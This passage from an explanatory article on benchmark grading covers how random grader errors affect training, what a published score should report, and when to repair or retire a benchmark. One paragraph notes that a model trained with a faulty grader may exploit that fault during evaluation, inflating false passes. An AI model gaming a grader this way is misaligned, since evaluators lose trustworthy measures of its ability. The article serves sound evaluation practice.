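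Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found similar tolerance of random errors when training a model to write short programs. They chose problems at random and reversed the test results for all of the model's attempts at each one. With 20% of the problems affected, the final score was within 1 point of normal training, though the interval extended to a loss of 2.9 points. The pattern of the errors mattered here too, since reversing the results of 10% of individual attempts lowered the model's best score by about 4 points, although the researchers ran that test only twice.

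A model trained with a faulty grader may use what it learned from that grader during an evaluation. If the evaluation uses the same grader, or one with the same fault, the false-pass rate could be much higher than in an audit of earlier models. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. An evaluator who didn't train the model can still repeat the audit for each new model.

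### What to report

Zhu and colleagues found that eight of their ten benchmarks didn't acknowledge weaknesses in their own design. A published score should come with enough detail for readers to judge how far to trust it:

- the version of the dataset, with a list of the tasks that have changed or gone since the last version
- the grader's name, version and settings, including the prompt and threshold for a model judge
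- the number of crashes and other cases without a verdict
- the results of the reference solution and the do-nothing submission
- the size of the audit sample, how the evaluator drew it, and how often the reviewers disagreed
- both error rates, with their denominators and intervals, separately for each model in a comparison
- the raw pass rate beside the corrected estimate, with the method and interval for the correction

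Fiedler adds that the report should explain which sources of random variation the interval covers, such as the choice of tasks, the audit sample or repeated runs of the judge.

A report can state much of this in a few lines. For the earlier example, it might read: "Pass rate 70.0% (700 of 1,000 tasks, dataset version 2, grader version 1.4). Two reviewers, unaware of the verdicts, checked 100 random passes and 100 random failures and found 8 false passes and 20 false failures. Estimated solve rate 70.4%, 95% interval 66% to 75%." A reader can see from the interval that a rival model scoring 72% isn't clearly better.

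### When to repair a benchmark and when to retire it

Repair makes sense when the evaluator can identify the faults and enough sound tasks will remain. After any repair, the evaluator should give the dataset or grader a new version number and shouldn't show old scores beside new ones without a warning. The evaluator should also correct every model's results, because correcting only the newest model's would give it an unfair lead.

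A benchmark can no longer rank the leading models if the remaining uncertainty about the grader is larger than the gaps between their scores, or if those scores are close to the ceiling, though it may still separate weaker models. The evaluator then has to decide whether repairing the benchmark again would take less work than writing new tasks. After its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI favoured new tasks. Leaked solutions are a stronger reason to retire a benchmark, because correcting the tests can't remove answers that a model has already learned.
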